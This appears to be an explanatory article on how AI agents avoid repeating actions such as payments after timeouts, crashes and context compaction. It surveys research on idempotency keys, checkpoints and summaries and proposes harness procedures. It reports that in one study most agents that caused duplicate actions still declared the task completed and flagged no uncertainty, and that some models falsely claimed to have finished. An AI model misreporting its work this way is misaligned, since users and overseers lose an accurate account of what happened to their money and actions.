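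An assistant can avoid the duplicate by never resending, but then Sara gets nothing if the first call was lost. A guaranteed time limit also solves the problem. Suppose no payment ever goes through more than two minutes after the harness sends the call, and the bank's list is never more than three minutes out of date. If Sara's payment isn't on the list at 10:06, the 10:01 call will never go through. Few services document such a limit, though.

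Reusing a key works without any time limit, provided the first call carried the key and the service still recognizes it when the retry arrives. The bank acts on each key at most once, so the stuck call and its resends produce no more than one payment. The harness keeps resending until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one payment goes through. A batch that stopped halfway must also resume where it left off.

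### What agents did in the LIMBO experiment

To see how agents handle these situations, Li built LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents did 12 kinds of task, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team. They could also wait on a simulated clock, ask a simulated human operator who could see what had really happened, and list anything they were unsure of in a final report.

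Li introduced 12 types of fault. Some were plain refusals, such as an outage or a "too many requests" error. In others, the service ran the call but lost the reply, ran it late, or ran only half of a batch. Under redelivery, the network delivered a call twice and the service ran both copies. A program then compared a log of every effect with what the task required. It counted a duplicate even if the agent later undid it, because a company that refunds a duplicate charge has still charged the customer twice.

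Across all its experiments, the study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. These are the duplicate rates for four of the faults when the agents had no extra help:

| What happened to the call | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, but the service reported an error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
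| It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| It ran twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ninth model, GPT-4.1, finished only 87% of its runs, so Li left it out of the averages.

After a lost reply, the frontier models nearly always checked first whether the call had taken effect, found that it had, and continued without repeating it. They also retried when needed. When the call had never run, agents completed 99% of tasks and caused duplicates in only 0.6%.

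The same habit failed with late commits. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published an announcement on the simulated LinkedIn, got a timeout, didn't find the post in the list and published it again. The first post then appeared at the 90-second mark. Given the same task and fault, GPT-6 Astra contacted the operator, and the announcement appeared once. Astra had the lowest duplicate rate after late commits, at 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest of the frontier models, at 72%.

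Redelivery gives the agent no error to react to, which is why eight models of very different ability all scored 74% or 75%. Only a key sent with the first call prevents the request from taking effect twice, and most of LIMBO's services didn't accept one. In Li's statistical analysis, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation for faults that a read-back could settle. For late commits and redelivery, the choice of model accounted for only 8%, while the service's rules accounted for 81%. The harness made little difference for either group of faults.

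Agents rarely told anyone about the duplicates. Of the 1,279 runs in the main experiment that produced a duplicate, 90% ended with the agent reporting the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The agent had no reason for doubt after redelivery, but an agent that had resent a call after a timeout knew enough to mention a possible duplicate.

Every task in these runs ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Li removed that sentence for six models and repeated the runs. Duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back could settle, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. They barely changed for redelivery, from 74% to 75%. People who ask an assistant to pay Sara don't normally add "exactly once", so the higher figures are probably closer to ordinary use. A developer can easily add the sentence to the assistant's standing instructions.

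### Why a delayed read-back did worse than none

When the read-back was delayed, the frontier models duplicated 31% of the non-idempotent actions that had gone through despite an error. They duplicated 28% when the read-back was up to date, but only 13% when there was no read-back. Without a read-back, the models asked the operator in 87% of cases. With one, they usually checked it, saw no sign of the action and trusted that result.

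LIMBO's Sent folder could be up to two minutes out of date. Suppose an agent sends an email, gets a timeout after 30 seconds, waits two minutes and checks the folder 150 seconds after sending. If the email actually went out at 90 seconds, it may not appear until 210 seconds. The agent followed the documentation but still sees an empty folder, because it counted the two minutes from the error. It had no way of knowing when the email went out. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending after a late commit caused a duplicate, and nearly all of them had delayed read-backs.

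Telling agents about the delay helps. When Li removed statements about it from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate on a matched set of runs rose from 22% to 34%.

The 13% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one platform in LIMBO lacked a read-back, and the operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 simulated minutes. Developers shouldn't remove a read-back because of this figure. It would be better to show how old an empty result is, so that the agent doesn't mistake "nothing yet" for "never happened".

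### Retries beneath the model

Many software libraries resend a failed call before any error reaches the model. Li tested a typical version, which resent a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a "too many requests" reply. With it, the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. If the reply was lost and the call had no key, the library repeated the action. Frontier models would have caught nearly all of these cases by checking, but they received only the success message from the resend.

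The automatic retries cut the average run from 1.7 simulated minutes to 0.7, with fewer tool calls and just as many completed tasks, so a developer who tracked only speed and completion would have kept them. Li also tested software that retried calls only after "too many requests" and "service unavailable" errors. This didn't cause the same harm, because in LIMBO those errors always mean that the call didn't run.

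Checking before each resend is safer, but it doesn't help much with late commits. The software that Mansoor and colleagues tested works this way. In LIMBO, Li's version of it raised exactly-once success from 59% to 62% for the weakest of four models and made almost no difference to the other three. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that without keys "a small window" for duplicates remains, but that window isn't small when commits are late.

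Li's own safety layer also attached keys where it could, and it told the model that the layer would check before any identical resend. The layer helped the weakest model considerably, but GPT-6 Sol relied on the promised check. After late commits, GPT-6 Sol referred the case to the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. A safety layer should tell the model that the outcome is unknown, without suggesting that a check will settle it.

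### Keys compared with waiting

Only two of LIMBO's 11 kinds of non-idempotent action originally accepted a key. When Li changed only the services, so that all 11 kinds accepted one, the overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% after late commits and from 74% to 7% under redelivery. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults.

The remaining duplicates occurred when agents omitted the key or changed it for the retry. In the runs with late commits, agents resent a call with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first call had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two cases an agent created a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. A harness that sets the key itself prevents both mistakes.

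Li also tested software that waited a set time before checking and resending. The table shows the share of late-commit runs in which every effect happened exactly once:

| Method | Call always 90 seconds late | Call 40 seconds to 2 hours late | Simulated minutes per run, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on their own | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
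| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys, attached by software | 93% | 94% | 1.5 |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting five minutes did slightly better than using keys. When delays ran up to two hours, even waiting an hour did worse than using keys and took more than 30 times as long. Li chose the range of delays, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to a real bank, but any fixed wait fails to cover delays longer than the wait.

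### From simulated faults to natural ones

LIMBO's duplicate rates come from runs in which Li deliberately caused a fault, so they don't show how often assistants pay people twice in everyday use. A 56% rate after late commits would lead to few double payments if late commits almost never happened. The figures for single models are also imprecise because LIMBO had only 12 kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra's 25%, for example, has a 95% interval from 13% to 42%.

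Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied unplanned failures in recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing code. An agent's code might add an item to a cart, create an address and then crash before placing the order. The agent sees the error, rewrites the code and runs it again, although the first two steps have already happened.

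Of the 200 cases they sampled, they could confirm such a partial run and judge what followed in 143. The agent's recovery did lasting harm in 30 of those, from which they estimate a rate of 24.6% across all such cases in the recordings. In 20 of the 30, the agent duplicated an action. In the other ten, it deleted something or took a wrong new action, such as ordering the wrong product, and no key would reliably prevent that. Only 9 of the 200 cases came from models released in 2026, so today's agents may do better.

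Trofimov and Novikov also ran a small trial in which GPT-OSS-20B supplied its own identifiers. This made no clear difference to the harm, because the model kept giving the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code. LIMBO's stronger models did this far less often, but the problem is another reason to have the harness supply the identifiers.

### When an old call undoes newer work

A successful retry doesn't cancel the original call. If the original arrives late, it can undo a newer change even when the action is idempotent, just as the delayed volume command turned the speaker back down to 5.

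*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026), a follow-up to LIMBO, reproduced this problem with real tools. One was a file-writing tool labeled idempotent. The original call emptied a file and paused before writing "AO". A retry wrote "AO", and a later call replaced that with "B-EXPANDED". When the original call resumed, it wrote "AO" over the first two characters, leaving "AOEXPANDED", which no call had requested.

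The software can wait for the original call to finish before it makes the next change, but this fails if the reply never comes. In nine test sequences with a lost reply, waiting completed none. Retrying regardless completed all nine, but three had the wrong result. A rule that went ahead only when the original call could do no harm completed six correctly and reported the other three as uncertain. Li picked these cases to expose the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

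### RetryBench's rule for a justified retry

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when an agent may retry:

retry is justified = the key protects it, or (in every situation that fits the evidence, the original call has ended and had no effect)

The first condition requires a guarantee from the service that repeating the operation with this particular key won't cause a second effect. The second requires proof that the original call didn't take effect and never will, which an ordinary empty read-back doesn't provide. After an empty read-back, the number of payments Sara ends up with depends on what really happened:

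| Agent's choice | First call ended without paying | First call still in progress | Payment made, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with another key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

RetryBench marks an unprotected retry as unjustified even when it happens to work, as in the left-hand column. The agent would have the same evidence in the other two situations, where retrying would cause a duplicate.

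The word "every" makes RetryBench's rule strict. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first call has gone through or still will. With the invented penalties used earlier for payments (40 for a duplicate, 10 for an omission and 1 for a question), the expected penalty is 2 for resending without a key, 9.5 for not resending, and 1 for asking somebody who can find out. Asking has the lowest expected penalty, so the assistant shouldn't resend, which is also the result under RetryBench's rule. For a cup of coffee, with penalties of 2 for a duplicate and 1 for an omission, the expected penalty for resending is only 0.1, so RetryBench's rule would delay the coffee for very little benefit.

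Liu and colleagues tested whether models follow the rule when the instructions spell out how the service treats keys. Each model had to recover from a timeout in one of four software tasks, such as publishing a release. The prompt gave the original key and, in some versions, a second key that was no use for this call. Only the description of the useless key changed. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, out of 40 decisions each:

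| Description of the useless key | Retried with the right key | Retried with the useless key | Left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

"Recovery key" is a misleading name for a key that can't recover anything, so some confusion is understandable. But the last description is accurate, and Luna still gave up on nearly half of those decisions when it could have retried safely. A test that counted only duplicates would have scored the last two rows the same. Results were similar with three new phrasings of each kind, with 27 correct retries out of 120 for "recovery key" and 113 out of 120 for neutral names.

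GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the right key every time in the original test. All three models ran with reasoning turned off, so Luna might do better with it on. A good score on a single decision is weak evidence of how a model will handle a whole task. In a related test, Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions, but in LIMBO, where it could take many steps, it caused duplicates after 65% of late commits.

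The order of the options mattered too. In a separate test without keys, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose "retry" 17 to 27 percentage points less often when it was listed first. A harness that shows the model only the key it has picked removes at least the problem with the names.

### Whether planning ahead helps

An agent has more to decide when a task has several steps. If an invoice call times out, it can wait, check whether the call went through, or move on to the next customer. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests software that plans up to six decisions ahead. The software keeps a list of every situation the agent could be in, given the evidence, and a safety check blocks any action that would cause new harm in even one of them, however unlikely. The software then chooses from the remaining actions,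 which may include checking, sending, waiting, undoing a step or handing the task to a person.

The choice depends on how long each service keeps a key valid, how far its read-backs lag, whether it sets a time limit on late commits, and which steps can be undone. It also depends on whether the service checks the user's permission when it accepts a call or when it carries the call out. In the second case, a late payment could arrive after the permission has run out.

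The planner safely completed 28 of 37 simulated situations, the same number as each of three simpler methods with the same safety check. It spent slightly less on simulated fees than a set of fixed rules (188 units against 192), but took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. Fixed rules are therefore good enough for problems of this size.

The planner's advice did help language models. Zhu and colleagues gave two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, 29 situations each. The models completed 9 of the 58 when they saw only the evidence, and 30 when they also saw the planner's suggested next step. Their false claims to have finished fell from 218 to 76. The safety check blocked harmful actions in both versions, so the advice mainly helped the models find something useful to do. Nobody tested whether advice from the fixed rules would have worked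 as well, but the tie in the first experiment suggests that it might. The software also had a complete list of the ways each service could behave, which no real bank provides.

### A procedure for retries

Before the first call, the harness should save the call and attach a key if the service accepts one. A key added later can't protect against the first call or against redelivery. If the service refuses the call with an error that it documents as meaning "not carried out", the harness can fix the problem or wait, and then try again. After a timeout or an unclear error, it should work through these steps in order:

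1. Resend the saved call with the same key, as long as the service still recognizes it, and repeat with pauses until there is a definite answer.
2. If the service doesn't accept keys, use a reliable read-back. If the payment is there, stop. If it isn't, resend only if the service can confirm that the first call has ended without effect.
3. If the service can't confirm this but guarantees a time limit, wait for that limit plus the read-back's delay, then check again. Resend if the payment is still missing. If the resend times out too, start the wait again.
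4. If there is no known limit, don't resend. Ask somebody who can see the service's own records, or report the outcome as uncertain.

An agent that restarts after a crash can follow the same steps if it still has the saved call and key.

Preventing a duplicate doesn't show whether the original action went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent's software just after an action had taken effect. When the software used keys and a saved record but didn't check the target's own records, none of the 100 trials produced a duplicate, but the software couldn't determine in any of them whether the action had gone through. The assistant therefore needs to get the service's answer or check the service's records before it tells the user that Sara has her money.

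When the assistant hands a case to a person, Zhu and colleagues recommend including the exact requests, the effects it knows about, what remains uncertain, the work still to do and the next actions it is allowed to take. The user needs a much shorter version:

> I sent Sara's $200 at 10:01, but the bank hasn't confirmed it. It may still go through, so I haven't sent it again. I've asked the bank to check.

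If the user writes "Pay Sara $200" again at 10:02, before the bank has answered the first request, the assistant should reply with this message. It shouldn't treat the repeat as evidence that the first payment failed.

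## Resuming after a crash or a loss of context

Unlike a timeout, a crash can leave the assistant unaware that it called the bank. The assistant may restart from a state saved before the payment, or continue from a summary that omits the payment, and either way paying Sara looks like the next step.

### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved state from which an agent can resume. It typically holds the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's place in its plan. Restoring a checkpoint resets all of these, but it doesn't reverse actions the agent has since taken in outside systems, such as a bank payment.

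Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of a $500 transfer to a man named Bob:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The model writes a call to transfer $500, including a reference number that it makes up. The bank pays Bob.
3. The agent contacts another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes.
4. The agent's software automatically restores the checkpoint.
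5. The model's context now contains no trace of the transfer, so the model writes the call again, with a different reference number.
6. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number and pays Bob another $500.

The bank's check for repeated reference numbers works only if the caller sends the same request after a restart. Conventional programs can be built to do that, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. Even with its randomness set to zero, small rounding differences in the chips that run it can change the text.

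Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B with simulated services. All 10 runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 control runs without a restore did. With so few runs, the true rate of duplicates after a restore could be as low as about 70%. The checkpoint always came just before the irreversible action, so the experiment doesn't show how often real crashes lead to duplicates.

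They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents, and found reports of problems with side effects in all of them. Tools ran again when LangGraph resumed, CrewAI resent emails, and retries in n8n charged customers repeatedly. None of the 12 guaranteed that each tool call would take effect exactly once. Bug reports show that these failures happen, but popular frameworks collect more reports than obscure ones, so the counts are weak evidence of which framework is safest.

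Some of this behavior is intentional. LangChain's *Use time travel*, part of the LangGraph documentation, explains that replaying from an old checkpoint runs the later steps again, including calls to models and outside services, and may give different results. Developers can also "fork" from a checkpoint, which starts a new branch with changed details. Both are useful for trying a different approach to a task, but neither reverses a payment that has already been made.

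### Comparing the new call with the old one

Zheng and colleagues propose software that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. The model ignores details that change from run to run, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and checks those that reflect intent, such as the recipient and the amount.

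If the new call matches the logged one, the software returns the recorded result without contacting the bank. If they differ, for example in who receives the money, the software blocks the new call, shows the agent the earlier one and requires an explicit new branch before the agent can continue. The log must also cover approvals, so that an approval the agent has already used doesn't count again after a restore.

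Nobody has evaluated this proposal. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the failure but didn't build the software, and they acknowledge that the model doing the comparison could misjudge a call.

Like a content hash, the comparison could also wrongly treat the payment for Sara's second concert ticket as a repeat of the first. Using each log entry for only one call would prevent this, though Zheng and colleagues don't mention such a rule.

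Recordings from AppWorld, the set of simulated apps described earlier, suggest that the problem isn't limited to payments. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that software matching repeated calls by their content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared details. But it would also have matched at least 250 actions that the tasks required, across 30 recordings. In one pattern, an agent emptied its shopping cart after a rejected order and then had to add the same product again. Their matching used fixed rules, and a language model that could see the empty cart might do better.

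### Recording each step

Durable execution avoids the comparison by saving the original call. The software records the result of every step as it finishes. After a crash, it runs the program again from an earlier point, but for each recorded step it supplies the saved result instead of doing the work again. Engineers call this replay. Sara's payment could have four steps:

1. The model writes the payment call.
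2. The harness creates an idempotency key.
3. The harness sends the call to the bank.
4. The assistant tells the user.

If the program crashes during step 4, replay supplies the first three results from the record and the bank receives nothing new. If it crashes during step 3, the harness still has the original call and key, so the model doesn't compose a new call. In Bob's case, composing a new call cost the extra $500.

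This only helps if the developer divides the work correctly. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed LangGraph program restarts at the beginning of the node where it stopped, not at the exact line. A node is a section of the program that may contain several actions. If one node pays Sara and then emails her, a failed email could lead to a second payment. LangChain therefore tells developers to put each side effect in its own "task", whose result LangGraph saves separately.

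LangGraph also has three settings for when to save. With "exit", it saves only when the run finishes, fails or pauses for a person, so a sudden crash loses everything since the last save. With "async", it saves while the next step is running, which leaves a small risk of losing a checkpoint. With "sync", it saves before the next step starts.

Even then, a program can complete a step and crash just before reporting it. Temporal, a widely used durable-execution system, describes this case in the *Activity Definition* page of its documentation. The history doesn't show the step as complete, so Temporal runs it again, and a customer may pay twice. Temporal recommends an idempotency key made from the IDs of the run and the step, which stay the same across retries. If every message starts a new run, this key has the same weakness as the position keys described earlier.

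Amazon's cloud service lets developers choose what happens to an interrupted step. By default, the step runs again, which AWS's *Idempotency and retries* calls at-least-once. Under at-most-once, the software confirms that it has saved a note of the step's start before running it. If it finds the note but no result after a crash, it reports the step as interrupted instead of running it again. The developer also has to turn off retries to keep the step from running more than once, because the at-most-once limit applies to each retry separately.

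This is how many payments Sara receives under each arrangement when the user wants one:

| When the program crashes | At-least-once, no key | At-most-once, no retries | At-least-once, saved key |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the step starts, before the call reaches the bank | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the bank pays, before the software saves the result | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After the software saves the result | 1 | 1 | 1 |

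With at-most-once and no retries, the step may not run at all, as the top row shows, although AWS's page describes this as a guarantee that it runs "exactly once". The assistant sees the same "interrupted" error in the top two rows, so it has to check with the bank whether Sara has her money. Only the saved key results in one payment in every row, provided the bank supports keys and still recognizes this one. AWS warns developers to generate the key inside a recorded step, because a key generated elsewhere changes on replay.

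Separate AWS guidance for agents, *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, recommends making every step idempotent before adding checkpoints at all.

### Frameworks that repeat recorded work

Documentation isn't always a reliable guide to what happens after a crash. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in versions available in July 2026. Khan replaced the language models with simple scripts and used a separate ledger to count the effects.

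LangGraph 1.2.9 behaved as documented after a planned pause and didn't repeat finished tasks. When Khan killed the program instead, LangGraph reran a finished task whose result it had already saved. The rerun increased the number of effects in the ledger from one to two.

CrewAI 1.15.2 had a fault that would be harder to notice. According to its documentation, it resumes "without re-running completed work". In Khan's test, the first step added 1 to a counter and the second, which crashed, was supposed to add 10. After the restore, CrewAI ran both steps from the original starting values. The counter ended at 11, the correct total, but the ledger recorded the first step's effect twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while CrewAI's own state looked correct.

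A third framework, pydantic-graph, caused no duplicates after a mid-step crash because it couldn't resume at all. The payment to Sara would then stay unfinished until somebody noticed.

These results apply to particular versions, and LangGraph had already fixed two similar faults by the time of the tests. The results are still a good reason for an assistant to check the bank's records after a crash instead of trusting the framework's.

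### When a summary replaces the conversation

An agent can lose track of its work without crashing. When a conversation gets too long for the model's context, the harness replaces most of it with a summary, a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new summary builds on the last, so a detail left out of one is missing from the next.

If the summary says "The user wants Sara paid $200" but leaves out the payment at 10:01, the model that continues from it could easily pay her again. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompts that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses for compaction. They call for a summary of progress, decisions, constraints and remaining steps, which comes with an instruction to "avoid duplicating work". They don't specifically call for receipts or a list of calls still waiting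 for a reply, which a payment assistant would need.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a completed action drops out of the context. The researchers took 300 points in recorded runs where Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was about to choose its next action. The model repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when that call was still in the context, and 48.8% of the time when it was removed.

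Over whole tasks, 29.0% of runs had at least one such repeat with the full history, compared with 57.3% with summaries. Adding a list of past actions to the summary barely helped, with repeats in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated itself least with its full history, but nearly three times as often after compaction.

These rates don't translate directly into double payments. Chen and colleagues counted a repeat only if it returned exactly the same result, as rereading a file does, whereas a second payment would return a new reference number. They also triggered compaction very early, at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. But the experiment shows that a written list isn't enough to stop a model from repeating itself. When software blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier results, Qwen3-8B still tried to make them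 in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block. Training the model to avoid its own past repeats cut the share of runs with repeats to 6.1%.

An agent working from a summary can also miss that its task is finished. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents stopped when they should have. Under a tight limit of about 2,000 tokens, agents stopped 44.6% of the time when working from a summary and 66.6% of the time with the full history. They stopped 77.2% of the time when the harness dropped the oldest messages and kept the recent ones word for word. The last few actions are therefore worth keeping verbatim, especially if one of them was a payment.

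Users have described similar failures in everyday work. The OpenAI forum post *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery* reports that Codex loses track of finished work after compaction and may repeat it, but resumes correctly if the user tells it to review the files and history first. Another user reports in *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS* that an agent spent more than three hours rereading the same files, starting over after each compaction. In *OpenAI models answer an older prompt instead of the current one*, Schmalbach describes models that suddenly answer an earlier message in a long session after the user has moved on. Nobody has established the cause.

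A better-documented case involves Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on March 26, 2026 meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

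None of these cases involves a double payment. Repeating a search mostly wastes time, but an assistant with access to a bank account could make the same mistake and send Sara another $200.

Summaries can add errors as well as lose facts. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked summaries written by two small open models against a list of what each agent was allowed to do. On new test tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained a false statement that something was approved, sometimes because a person had withdrawn the approval. These are minimum figures, since Chu's reviewers read only summaries that a program had flagged. In 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, the model invented a restriction, which could lead an assistant to ask the user for permission it already had.

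The safest source after compaction is the request record that the harness keeps outside the context. The harness should add the current entries directly to the context, without having the model rewrite them. It should also note whether the assistant was working or waiting for the user. For example, if the assistant had just reported Sara's payment, it was waiting for the user and has nothing to continue.

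### Messages that arrive again

A crash can also make a message arrive again, because many messaging services resend a message until the receiver acknowledges it. If the assistant pays Sara and crashes before acknowledging the 10:00 message, the service resends that message after the restart, and the repeated request looks like a new one.

The harness should save the message and its ID, acknowledge it, and only then let the assistant act. If it acknowledged the message before saving it, a crash in between would lose the request and Sara would get nothing. The saved ID lets the harness recognize the second copy and attach it to the existing record.

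Zheng and colleagues' survey includes two cases of this kind. The OpenClaw project issued a security advisory because its open-source assistant could process the same incoming chat message twice. Users of OpenHands, a coding agent, reported that messages went out twice and started the agent twice.

An approval can also arrive twice. Suppose the assistant pauses to ask whether to pay Sara, the user taps "Yes" once, and the phone sends the tap twice. Khan found that LangGraph ignored a second answer that came after the run had finished. But when two separate processes received the answer at the same time, both resumed the run and the effect happened twice, in all ten repetitions. With more processes, the effect usually happened once per process. A duplicate was possible for as long as the approved action was running, so a slow payment is at greater risk than a fast one. Khan's fix requires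 each process to claim the answer in a shared database before acting, and allows only one to proceed.

### A procedure for resuming

After a crash or compaction, the harness should go through these steps before the model writes any new calls:

1. **Load the record.** Read it from storage outside the model's context, and claim it so that no other copy of the assistant works on it at the same time.
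2. **Reconcile unfinished actions.** Check with each service what happened to every call that has no final result.
3. **Read new messages.** The user may have cancelled the payment, changed the amount or asked about it while the assistant was down.
4. **Check the intent.** After a long gap, ask whether the user still wants whatever remains undone.
5. **Continue.** Give the model the updated record and start from the first unfinished action.

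For the second step, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) sets out different rules for different crash points. If the harness saved the call but never sent it, it can send the call with the original key. If the service acted but the receipt never arrived, the harness should look up the action under the same key. If a receipt already exists, the harness should return it without repeating the action. If the service can't determine whether the action happened, the rule for justified retries from the previous section applies.

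The assistant should reconcile before it asks the user, because the result may make the question unnecessary. If the bank paid Sara at 10:01, the assistant only has to report the payment.

The assistant should ask after a shorter gap for some tasks than for others. A request for a taxi may be out of date after 20 minutes, while a rent payment due on the first of the month is probably still wanted on the second. Under the earlier rule for weighing harms, if an unwanted payment is as harmful as a duplicate, the assistant should ask once there is more than a 2.5% chance that the user no longer wants the payment. The chance is probably lower than that after a two-minute restart, but it could easily be higher after three days, because the user may have given up on the assistant and paid Sara in cash, which the bank's records wouldn't show as a payment to her.

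In that case, the assistant could write:

> I was interrupted on Monday before I could pay Sara $200. The bank has confirmed that it didn't receive the payment. Do you still want me to send it, or have you already paid her another way?

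## Purchases and payments

An online shop gives an assistant more evidence about a repeated request than a bank does. A bank transfer has little more than an amount and a recipient, while an order also has a list of goods, a price, a delivery date and a status. For example, a hypothetical household orders groceries through an assistant about once a week.

### The same groceries, five minutes later

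At 6:00 pm the user writes "Order the usual groceries", and the assistant orders two cartons of milk, bread, eggs and coffee for $62. The same message arrives at 6:05.

When a user asks for the same groceries twice, the assistant should first check the status of the first order. If the shop declined the card, the assistant should fix the payment and place one order. If the shop accepted the order, a second one would bring the household four cartons of milk and two loaves, twice what it normally wants. The assistant should then tell the user when the first order will arrive instead of placing another. If the second request gives a different delivery address, the assistant should treat it as new, since the user may also be shopping for a parent.

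A household's usual buying pattern also suggests that a quick repeat is a duplicate, but this evidence is easy to overrate. Suppose this household really wants a second order within the hour after 1 in every 100 orders, and the user sends a needless follow-up after only 4 in every 100. One quick repeat in five is then a real order, so the assistant shouldn't ignore them all. It has to compare how often the household wants more with how often the user sends needless follow-ups, and an order history shows only the first.

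### The same order a week later

If the message arrives again the next week, after the delivery, it's almost certainly a new request. The assistant should place the order without asking, unless the household has a standing weekly order that already covers it.

The status of the last order is a better guide than the user's usual buying rhythm when the two conflict. If last week's groceries never came, a user who asks for groceries again may be asking where they are. Buying rhythm also depends on the product. A week is a normal gap between milk purchases, but somebody who writes "Order the washing machine" a week after buying one is probably waiting for the delivery.

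A request for "the usual groceries" specifies the goods but not the price. If the total has risen from $62 to $95, the request is still new, but the assistant should show the user the total before paying.

### "Get two more"

This message asks for something further, so the assistant mainly has to work out what to count from. If the conversation was about milk, the user most likely wants four cartons in all. The right instruction to the shop depends on what happened to the first two:

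| First two cartons | Right instruction | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the cart | Change the quantity to 4 | Setting it to 2, which adds nothing |
| Bought | New order for 2 | New order for 4, making 6 |
| Order failed | New order for 4 | New order for 2, leaving 2 missing |

The first row is the safest to retry. The *Checkout* reference for the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, specifies that an update to the cart replaces the whole list of items. Sending "milk: 4" twice therefore still leaves four cartons. But the assistant also has to resend the bread, eggs and coffee, or the update will remove them.

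Once the shop has accepted the first order, whether to place a second may depend on the price. Two cartons of milk at $3 each cost $6, and a separate delivery might add another $6. A user who said "get two more" probably expected the milk to come with everything else, so the assistant should check whether the shop can add it to the first order and, if not, tell the user about the delivery fee.

If the user then writes "get two more" again, the original problem returns, because they may want four cartons or six.

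### The Dash Button

Amazon dealt with a version of this problem in 2015, when it introduced the Dash Button, a small Wi-Fi button that ordered one product, such as detergent, when pressed. A second press looked exactly like the first and came with no words to interpret. Amazon said that, by default, the button would respond "only to your first press until your order is delivered" (quoted in Fortune, 2015).

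eWeek's *With Amazon Dash Button, Home Goods a Push Away* says customers could turn this off and allow several orders at once. Each order sent an alert to the customer's phone, and Netimperative's *Amazon debuts branded dash buttons for one click orders* (2015) says the customer then had 30 minutes to cancel.

The default prevented repeat orders when a toddler or pet pressed the button, or when customers forgot they had already ordered. Ten presses on the detergent button produced one pack. But someone who pressed the coffee button twice to get extra for guests would also get one pack, and might not find out until it arrived. If a parcel was lost, the button could stay locked when the customer needed a replacement.

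Waiting for delivery is still a better rule than a fixed time limit. Compare it with a rule that ignores repeats for 24 hours:

| Second request | 24-hour limit | Dash Button default |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes later, first order accepted | Ignores it, probably right | Ignores it, probably right |
| A week later, first order delivered | Orders, right | Orders, right |
| A week later, first order still on its way | Orders, risking a duplicate | Ignores it, probably right |
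| Two more wanted before delivery | Ignores it, wrong | Ignores it, wrong |

An assistant can start from the same default and avoid most of the loss in the last row, because it can understand a phrase like "two more" and reply to the user. When it can't tell whether a request is a repeat, it might write, "Your coffee arrives on Thursday. Do you want another pack as well?"

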